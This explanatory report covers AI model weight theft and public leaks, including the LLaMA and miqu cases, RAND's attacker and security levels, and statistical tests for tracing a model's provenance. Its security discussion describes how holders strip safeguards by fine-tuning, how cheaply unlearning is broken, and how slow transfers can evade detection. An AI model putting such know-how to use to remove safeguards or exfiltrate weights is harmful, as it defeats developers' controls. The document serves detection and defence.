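# Leaked and secretly stolen AI model weights: what can be detected from outside

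## What it means for model weights to be stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. When someone asks a chatbot a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in billions of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo of the research organization RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs describe the weights as "just a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them. After training, the weights are stored in one or more ordinary computer files, and anyone who has those files can run the model without its developer.

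Many developers keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models' answers. A weight compromise occurs when someone accesses or copies those weights without authorization. Regulators, customers and the public have reason to care whether this has happened, because a stolen model can do harm far from the company that lost control of it. But much of the direct evidence is inside that company.

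### What the holder can do

Someone who has a model's weights needs only two other things to use it, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024): computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts. A thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 750 words, assuming the thief owns or can rent suitable chips. Training a model from scratch costs vastly more. RAND cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A stolen weight file also works at once, with no further research by the thief, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

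A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, block suspicious ones, close accounts and repair faults. It can't monitor or control a stolen copy on someone else's machines in this way. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), anyone who holds the model can trivially switch these off.

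Other safeguards, such as a learned habit of refusing to help with weapons, are part of the weights themselves. Anyone who has the file has these safeguards too, but can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken leading versions of it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. More resistant methods exist, though nobody has yet shown that they work on frontier models. This evidence comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose, but it should apply to stolen weights too, because fine-tuning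 doesn't depend on how the holder got the file. A developer that never planned to publish its weights may have done even less to make its model resist tampering.

How long a stolen model keeps its value depends on what the thief wants from it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which puts freely downloadable models only several months behind the best private ones. If that gap holds, a stolen model puts a rival only months ahead of what it could download freely, unless the rival also learns from it how to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them. The gap matters much less to a thief who wants help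 with a cyberattack or a weapon, because a model that can give such help today can still give it after better models appear.

### File sizes and transfer times

The size of a weight file follows from the number of weights and the space each one takes. At the common precision of 2 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) fills 140 gigabytes. Network speeds count bits, and a byte has eight, so the transfer time in seconds is

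$$t = \frac{8 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{network speed in bits per second}}$$

Copying a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight over a 1-gigabit-per-second line takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. A thief can reduce the file size by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and changes the model slightly. At 4 bits per weight, the same model fits in 35 gigabytes.

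| File | 10 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GB (70 billion parameters, 4 bits each) | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 140 GB (70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each) | 31 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 TB | 9 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

These figures assume that the thief can use the connection's full speed. RAND, which estimated in 2024 that frontier models reach terabytes, says their size helps defenders because an unusual terabyte leaving the building is easier to notice than a stray document. Size helps less against a patient thief, who could spread a terabyte over 30 days at about 3 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video stream. Developers can cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and a cap of 1 megabit per second would stretch the same transfer to three months. Some of the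 experts RAND interviewed thought such caps were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and crippling. With or without a cap, the developer or its network provider is in a position to see the traffic, but a journalist or a customer is not.

### Theft as copying

Someone who steals model weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer's service runs as before. According to SecurityWeek, advanced attackers can do this without altering the original file, so a thief could misuse the copy without anyone knowing.

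The word "theft" also runs together several events that need not happen at the same time, or at all:

- **Access.** Someone reaches the weights without permission, or uses legitimate permission for an illegitimate purpose. An intruder may get this far and take nothing.
- **Copying.** The person makes a duplicate, perhaps on another machine inside the same company.
- **Exfiltration.** The duplicate leaves the developer's systems, over a network or on a drive in someone's bag.
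- **Publication.** Someone posts the weights where others can download them. A thief who wants to keep an advantage will skip this.
- **Use.** The holder runs the model, fine-tunes it, studies it or passes it on.

Suppose an intruder enters a developer's network in March, finds the weights in June, sends them out slowly over the summer and runs the model in a closed facility for the next three years. An outsider watching download sites would see no sign of the theft. The developer might discover the intrusion in the second year and still be unable to tell whether the intruder took the weights. Intrusion and theft are separate findings, and either can be established without the other.

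Security specialists call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery the dwell time. RAND writes that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years. It cites a 2017 study of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. How long a flaw stays secret is only indirect evidence of how long an intruder goes undiscovered. RAND's interviews provide more direct evidence, since many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

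### Leaks, covert thefts, open releases and distillation

A public leak is a weight compromise in which someone posts the weights where anyone can find them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's "miqu" in 2024. In a covert theft, the thief keeps the copy private and tries to stay unnoticed. Both may begin with the same kind of unauthorized copy. They differ only in that a leak ends in publication, the one event that anyone with an internet connection can observe.

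An authorized open release has much the same technical result as a public leak. Meta released Llama 4 this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, no one can recall weights after release, because hosting sites can take down their copies but determined users will find others. A developer that plans to publish weights can first filter dangerous material out of the training data and test how much harm a maliciously fine-tuned version could do, but a theft or leak can happen before that work is done.

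Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and rivals do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could examine those exchanges because they passed through its own service, but a thief who already has the weights can ask the same questions in private. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. Detection needs to separate the two, since a distilled model may sound like its teacher even though nobody stole the weights.

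Loose use of these words also makes some statements seem contradictory. RAND wrote in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of weight theft as of December 2025. Both can be right only if "theft" excludes public leaks. The date of the second statement also matters because intruders continue to breach AI companies. In October 2026, criminals stole billing information and AI-specific data from the infrastructure company Fireworks, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

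### Attackers and security levels

Whether a theft stays hidden depends a good deal on who commits it. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes are points on a continuous scale, and the figures given for each are rough upper limits for a single operation.

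| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but far better access | $1 million |
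| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The budgets understate a state's capabilities because they leave out the tools, access and undisclosed software flaws that an intelligence agency has collected over decades and can reuse on other targets.

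Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, describing the protection needed against it. RAND defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many foreign intelligence agencies. The wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most attacks to which the world's most capable institutions give top priority. RAND's 2026 follow-up keeps these definitions but calls the levels WSLs, for weight security levels, to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting research ideas.

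A system at SL4 can stop most OC4 operations and still have its weights stolen. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year, and it warns that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than any single one. For illustration, if each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is about 65 percent.

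The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy.

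A security level measures how hard the weights are to steal, not how likely anyone is to notice a theft, although the higher levels do require closer monitoring inside the company. If a developer meets only SL3, an outsider can infer some protection against criminals and disgruntled staff. The outsider cannot assume the same for OC4 and OC5 attackers, who are also the most skilled at staying hidden.

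### The outsider's question

An outsider is anyone without access to the developer's internal systems and logs. This usually includes regulators, researchers, journalists and customers. An intelligence agency that spies on the thief is also an outsider, even though it may see far more than the others, but an auditor with full access to the developer's logs is not. External detection means learning that weights have been leaked or stolen from evidence held outside the developer, such as a file on a download site or the answers of a suspicious model.

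For each of the five events, from access to use, the question is whether an outsider can learn of it, how soon, and how reliably. Reliability has two measures. A method's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a compromise that has happened. Checking download sites every day, for example, would catch nearly every public leak but miss every thief who never publishes the weights. A method's false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a compromise, or a match between two models, where there is none.

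## The leaks that became public: LLaMA in 2023 and miqu in 2024

Meta's LLaMA appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, an unpublished model from the French company Mistral appeared on the same board under the name "miqu". Outsiders noticed both leaks almost immediately, partly because each developer had already given copies to people outside the company and because whoever leaked the files wanted others to find them.

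### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. The license ruled out commercial use. Three months before the announcement, Meta had shut down Galactica, an openly available science chatbot, after three days of criticism. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, traces LLaMA's application process to that episode.

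Applicants gave Meta an email address and could download LLaMA once the company had vetted them, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. They then had the complete weights on their own machines. The license prohibited them from sharing the files, but Meta had no technical means of stopping them.

Someone leaked LLaMA's weights within a week of their release. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a link in a chatbot thread on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. Most accounts give Friday, 3 March, including CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Time zones don't explain the difference, since 9:45 p.m. in India is still Thursday morning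 in New York.

The link led to a torrent, a method of sharing files in which everyone who downloads also passes pieces on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's page for LLaMA on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposal was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included a link to Meta's form for requesting access to the model. Analytics India Magazine read this as a dig at the approval process. The proposal also made the leak visible to the Meta staff who maintained the page.

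### Were the files genuine?

The size of the download was a first clue that the leak was genuine. Together, the four models have about 118 billion parameters, which would take up 236 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and the leaked set was 235 gigabytes. A forger could have matched that size. People with access to the official files provided better evidence. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that the leaked version matched the one Meta was distributing.

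Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn (2023), got a similar result more or less by accident. While the torrent was slowly downloading, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found that one contained a working link to Meta's servers. Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had apparently left it in the torrent by mistake.

Presser used the link to download all four models from Meta in 98 minutes, then opened the 4chan torrent using those files. The torrent software began sharing them immediately, as Presser explains on the GitHub page for the download script. A torrent includes a checksum for each piece of data, a short number computed from the contents, and the software shares only pieces that match their checksums. The files on Meta's servers were therefore identical to the files from 4chan.

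Both checks worked because Meta had distributed the real model to outsiders. When a developer has never shared a model's weights, outsiders have no official copy to compare with a suspected leak.

### What Meta did about it

Meta's first visible response was to disable the download link, about two hours after Presser publicly announced it around 4 March. The link had been in the torrent from the beginning, so either Meta had not yet gone through the leaked files, or it had seen the link and left it open.

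Closing it achieved little, because within about 90 minutes Presser had copied everything to a storage service that didn't charge for downloads and changed the script to fetch the files from there. The announcement of the new location drew more than 140,000 views. Presser assumed thousands of people downloaded the model this way, but no count exists to confirm it.

Meta next turned to the sites that hosted copies. On 6 March it sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, which complied. One of the notices survives in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread by osanseviero that relays Meta's complaint about "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties" and invites both sides to discuss it in public. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks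 Online*.

Two weeks later, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository (project folder), which contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere rather than the weights themselves. In the notice, dated 20 March, Meta (2023) stated that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub took down the entire network of 403 repositories.

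The torrents kept circulating. CyberScoop found several within days, and Meta had no single host to send a notice to. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that trying to keep the model behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

A Meta spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. VICE pointed out that this did not deny the leak. When The Verge asked whether the files were authentic and where they had come from, Meta refused to answer. The takedown notices gave outsiders better evidence than the press statement, because by demanding the removal of the files as its own property, Meta in effect confirmed that they were real.

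### Who leaked it

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the leaker, who used the handle "llamanon" (a pun on "anonymous"). Reports from the time don't give a real name.

Meta was probably in a much better position to identify the leaker. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left in a "unique identifier code" meant to track down leakers. Presser's more detailed account suggests that this was the personal download link. Presser reasoned that Meta must have kept a list of the links it had sent out and could search it for the one in the torrent. That is a guess about Meta's records, though a sensible one. It would also mean that the leaker was an approved outsider and not a Meta employee, which is what Presser believed.

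Even a perfect match would have identified only the account that received the link. A colleague with access to the same inbox, or someone who had broken into it, could have posted the model. Meta held the list, so outsiders had to rely on Meta to learn which institution the model had leaked from.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

The leaked model spread quickly among hobbyists. Over the first weekend they got a quantized version running on a single consumer graphics card, and one researcher ran the smallest model on an ordinary desktop processor. The Verge quoted differing views on the danger. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, responding to such warnings in general, said that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for a while and that there seemed to be no documented cases.

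On 6 June 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that with so few protections Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". Their examples of actual misuse were modest. People had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford University had withdrawn a chatbot built on it, Alpaca, after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca is weak evidence of harm from the leak, because its developers were academic researchers, the group Meta had meant to reach.

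The senators' questions show what outsiders still didn't know three months after the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against redistribution, and what it had done to track where the model went. They also requested copies of any takedown notices, but did not ask who the leaker was. Meta had until 15 June to reply. When VentureBeat asked Zuckerberg about the letter, he declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

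According to Goldman, demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote directly to Zuckerberg and other executives to urge them to publish the next version, and the executives began to discuss in weekly calls whether to do so. On 18 July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use. The leak was only one influence on this decision, since Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, already wanted an open release. Still, the release was close to the opposite of what Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI had feared. She had told The Verge that the leak would make people less willing to share models.

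### Miqu: three days of guessing

Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. The page did not list a developer. Later that day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan, where people began trying the model.

The upload consisted of three versions of the same model, quantized to different degrees. The file list in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* gives their sizes as 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. The upload did not include the full-precision weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, so even the largest file was only about a third of the full size. Another user soon converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which made them easier to modify but couldn't restore the detail that quantization had removed.

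The model attracted attention because it performed so well. On the EQ-Bench test, it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. VentureBeat followed the speculation as it spread from 4chan to X and LinkedIn. The model's Hugging Face page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some people suspected a publicity stunt, because Mistral often released models by torrent without an announcement, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

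The last of these guesses was right. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that the leaker was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The employee had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few selected customers. Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer. Mistral may have identified whose copy it was from the watermark, a mark that lets the owner recognize a copy later, but Mensch did not explain how the company knew.

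Mistral made no public attempt to get the model removed. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". VentureBeat described this as a comment, but the file history shows an edit to the model's description from Mensch's account. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* also reported no sign that the company planned to have the files taken down. About a year later, all three files were still there.

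A takedown would have met resistance anyway. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user proposed removing the model out of respect for Mistral, and others answered that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. By then people were also building on it. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model made by stacking overlapping blocks of miqu's layers, and credits both Mistral's "unreleased" original and the leaked copy. Removing the first upload would not have removed derivatives like this one.

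### The two timelines compared

| | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Who had legitimate copies | Approved researchers; number not public at the time of the senators' letter | A few selected customers |
| Date of posting | 2 or 3 March 2023 | About 28 January 2024 |
| Who noticed first | 4chan users | 4chan users |
| Delay from posting to notice | Same day | Same day |
| Delay from posting to confirmation | Five or six days at most, and only by a statement that did not deny it | About three days, in plain words |
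| What takedowns achieved | Removed copies on Hugging Face and links on GitHub; torrents survived | Mistral asked for none; files still online a year later |
| Public identification of the leaker | None known | Described as a customer's employee, without a name |

Users of a public forum noticed within hours that something unusual had appeared, but confirmation came from other people. With miqu, it was unclear whose model it was until the developer said so. Meta never confirmed the LLaMA leak as directly, but the torrent carried the model's name and outsiders could compare the leaked files with the official ones.

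The two cases also show that a developer's use of takedowns is a poor guide to whether a leak is genuine. Meta spent weeks trying to get copies of LLaMA taken down, while Mistral left miqu online and joked about it, even though that leak was genuine too.

### Why these leaks were easy to see

Meta and Mistral had supplied copies of the weights themselves, so neither leaker had to break in. Each leak happened when a recipient made the weights public. Security staff watching Meta's network for a suspicious transfer would have seen an approved researcher using a valid link, as other approved researchers did. Better defenses against intruders would not have prevented either leak, and we can learn almost nothing from the two cases about how visible an intrusion would be.

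Both leakers also tried to attract attention. They posted on a board whose users collect and test chatbots, and in LLaMA's case someone advertised the torrent on the developer's own page. Miqu is the more instructive case because its label did not identify the developer. If the same file had been uploaded under a dull name, with no link from 4chan and no mention of Mistral, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Strong test results would probably have exposed it eventually, once someone tested it.

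### The date of posting and the date of taking

News reports date a leak from when the files appear online, but the leaker may have obtained them much earlier.

Meta opened applications for LLaMA on 24 February, so an approved researcher could have had the weights for about a week at most before they reached 4chan. For miqu, the gap could be months. Mensch said the model finished its initial training on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Customers got it at some point after that, and the employee could have copied the files at any time between then and late January. The copy could therefore have existed for up to four months with nothing for an outsider to find.

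A public posting also doesn't reveal who else received a copy. If the employee had given miqu to a friend in November, and the friend had kept quiet, the upload in January would have looked the same. Any other approved researcher or early customer could also have shared the weights privately without causing a public leak. A regulator trying to work out how long a model has been exposed should therefore count from the day the developer first let a copy out, and usually only the developer can supply that date.

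## How to tell whether a suspect model is a stolen copy

When miqu appeared anonymously, people guessed at its origin from its name, prompt format and test scores. Researchers have since published statistical tests that can show whether two models are related. The choice of test depends on whether the investigator has the suspect model's weight file or can only send questions to a service that runs it.

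The tests compare the suspect with a possible original, so the investigator needs some access to both. That is easy if the original developer has published the weights. If the weights are private, a regulator or journalist must either ask the developer to run the comparison or rely on answers from the developer's public service.

A match shows only that two models are related. Whether one is a stolen copy of the other also depends on licenses, contracts and who had legitimate access.

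### Architecture, tokenizer and prompt format

An investigator who has the suspect model's file can start by comparing the two models' architectures, such as the number of layers and the size of each. The investigator can then compare the tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and the prompt formats, which mark where the user's words begin and end. These checks take minutes and help narrow down the candidates.

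A matching architecture can't prove that a suspect model is a stolen copy, because developers often reuse each other's designs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 public models that all have the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The models belonged to six unrelated families, each descended from a different model trained from scratch.

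A mismatch doesn't rule out copying either. StripedHyena-Nous-7B and Mistral 7B have different architectures, but when Zhu and colleagues compared them part by part, they found that some parts had probably come from the same source.

### A statistical test on the weights

Comparing the weights themselves gives much stronger evidence. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it, and a fine-tuned copy inherits the effects of its parent's random start. Zhu and colleagues therefore try to disprove the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers. Two models can be independent in this sense even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

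The test compares the two models' hidden units, which are small processing elements in each layer with their own rows of weights. A layer may have 10,000 of them. Unit 7 in a fine-tuned copy usually still resembles unit 7 in the parent, whereas in unrelated models, unit 7 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 7 of the other than unit 4,000.

1. For one layer, the investigator measures the similarity between every unit in the first model and every unit in the second.
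2. An algorithm pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. The investigator checks whether paired units have the same position in both models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\,(i - m(i))^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

4. A standard formula turns $r$ into a p-value for the layer, and another combines the p-values of all the layers into one.

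Here $h$ is the number of units and $m(i)$ is the position of the unit paired with unit $i$. If every unit is paired with its counterpart, $r$ equals 1. For unrelated models, $r$ stays close to 0, and with 10,000 units it would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance.

The p-value is the probability that independent models would match at least this well by chance. An investigator who reports a match only when the p-value is below one in a million accepts a false alarm rate of one in a million. This guarantee depends on the original developer having trained its model in a standard way, but not on how the suspect was trained, so the developer can test a file from someone it doesn't trust.

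The 21 Llama-type models form 210 pairs, and Zhu and colleagues detected all 69 of the related pairs. In the comparisons they list for Llama 2, the related models had p-values at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could represent, while the unrelated models had p-values from 0.16 to 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

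The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not flag these models as related.

A model can still be matched to its original after quantization, which the miqu leaker's files had undergone. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples taken from the same positions in two weight files. It gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B a similarity of 0.998 with the full-precision original, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, so a scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

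In a trial on public models, the method identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The result is good, but the sample is small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, an actual false alarm rate of nearly 3 percent could produce no errors among them.

### Identifying miqu

Zhu and colleagues ran their test on a converted version of the miqu file and Llama 2 70B, and got the same minimum p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. When they tested two other 70-billion-parameter models with the same architecture against Llama 2, the p-values were 0.57 for Llama 3.1 and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin. Miqu is therefore almost certainly descended from Llama 2.

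That doesn't show that Mistral made it, because Llama 2's weights were public and anyone with enough computing power could have retrained it. An outsider who ran this test in January 2024 might have ruled Mistral out, since the company was known for training its own models. VentureBeat also seems to have confused the models' ancestry. It described Mixtral, Mistral's best public model at the time, as a retrained Llama 2, but later researchers class Mistral's models and Llama 2 as independent in origin.

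The clues pointing to Mistral were much weaker evidence, because a prankster could have copied Mistral's prompt format and chosen a name that hinted at the company. The high test scores showed that a capable developer had worked on the model, but not which one.

Mistral could have settled the question by comparing how miqu and its own private copy each differed from Llama 2. Subtracting Llama 2's weights from those of a retrained version leaves only the effect of the retraining. Bin Adil and Aamir use such differences to work out which models someone has blended, and report that separate training runs produce nearly unrelated differences. If miqu's difference from Llama 2 closely matched that of Mistral's private copy, that would be strong evidence that miqu was Mistral's work. But nobody outside Mistral and its early customers had a copy to compare, and outsiders became sure only when Mistral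 confirmed it.

### Watermarks that identify the recipient

Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy. If a developer puts a different mark in each recipient's copy, the mark can show whose copy leaked.

Suppose a developer has 50 early customers. It makes tiny changes to the weights in each customer's copy to encode a different pattern of 32 zeros and ones, repeated enough to survive quantization. When a copy turns up online, the developer reads the pattern and looks up which customer received it. If an unmarked model produced zeros and ones at random, its chance of matching any of the 50 patterns would be 50 divided by 2³², or about 1 in 86 million.

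A developer can also put the mark in the model's answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained to memorize a random string, which the developer can later check for by asking the suspect model questions. This works even if the suspect is available only as a service. Researchers often call such planted marks fingerprints too, although strictly a fingerprint is something the model already had.

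A recipient's mark identifies the copy but not the person who took it. Mistral's mark might have led to a particular customer, but finding the employee responsible would have required the customer's records or a confession. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did not say whether each customer had a different mark.

The method is also of little use against an intruder who takes the developer's master copy, which may carry no recipient's mark. An outsider usually can't read a watermark without the developer's help, because the developer keeps the pattern secret.

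### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights too, so the accusation was about credit and licensing, not leaked or stolen weights. The case is still useful because people disagreed about what the comparison meant even though both sets of weights were public.

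In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary within four matrices in each layer. They plotted this spread from the first layer to the last and compared the curves between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the dozen models they examined scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

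They concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. As evidence, they showed that a documented upcycling of an older Qwen model had produced similar curves. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, and they guessed that Huawei had replaced part of the original.

The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to TMTPost.

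Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, stating that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had properly licensed and labeled all of it, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Using open-source code would explain the copyright line, since a company can use another company's program for running models without copying anyone's weights.

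The source of the accusation was hard to assess. TMTPost reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. But anyone with the two weight files could repeat the calculation, so checking it didn't require trusting the author.

How strongly a correlation of 0.927 suggests copying depends on how often unrelated models score as high, and Yoon and colleagues had looked at only a dozen models. In *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026), Chen, Shang and Liu applied the same measure to 27 pairs of independently trained models. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above 0.927. Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model of similar size reached 0.956. A score like Pangu's would therefore not be very surprising even if Huawei's model were unrelated to Qwen.

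Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores in some of their charts. If they also rescaled the scores in their table, those figures are not comparable with 0.927, but the table's negative scores for another method suggest that they didn't. They also did not test Pangu itself.

The known fine-tunes all scored 0.997 or more, well above Pangu, but a model that someone had rebuilt and then trained on trillions more tokens might drift further from its parent. The correlation was a good reason to examine Pangu more closely, but it does not establish that Huawei copied Qwen.

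### When the investigator can only ask questions

If the suspect model is available only as a service, the investigator has to work from its answers. The investigator can ask two services the same questions and compare the answers, but this is hard because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in many ways.

*Model equality testing* deals with this by comparing whole samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave models the openings of Wikipedia passages to continue and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. Let $S_{AA}$ be the average count for two answers from model A, $S_{BB}$ the average for two from model B, and $S_{AB}$ the average for one from each. The distance between the models is then

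$$D = S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$$

If A and B are the same model, $D$ should be close to zero. The investigator repeatedly shuffles the two samples together and recalculates $D$ to find out how large it can get by chance.

This test's null hypothesis is that the models are the same, the reverse of the weight test's, so a low p-value is evidence that they differ. The test suits a customer who wants to know whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises, and an audit costs less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues checked 31 services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights.

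The test is too sensitive to small changes to identify stolen copies reliably. Even after light fine-tuning, it classified a model as different more than half the time, so a thief's slightly modified copy would often look like a different model. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are the same either, since the sample may have been too small.

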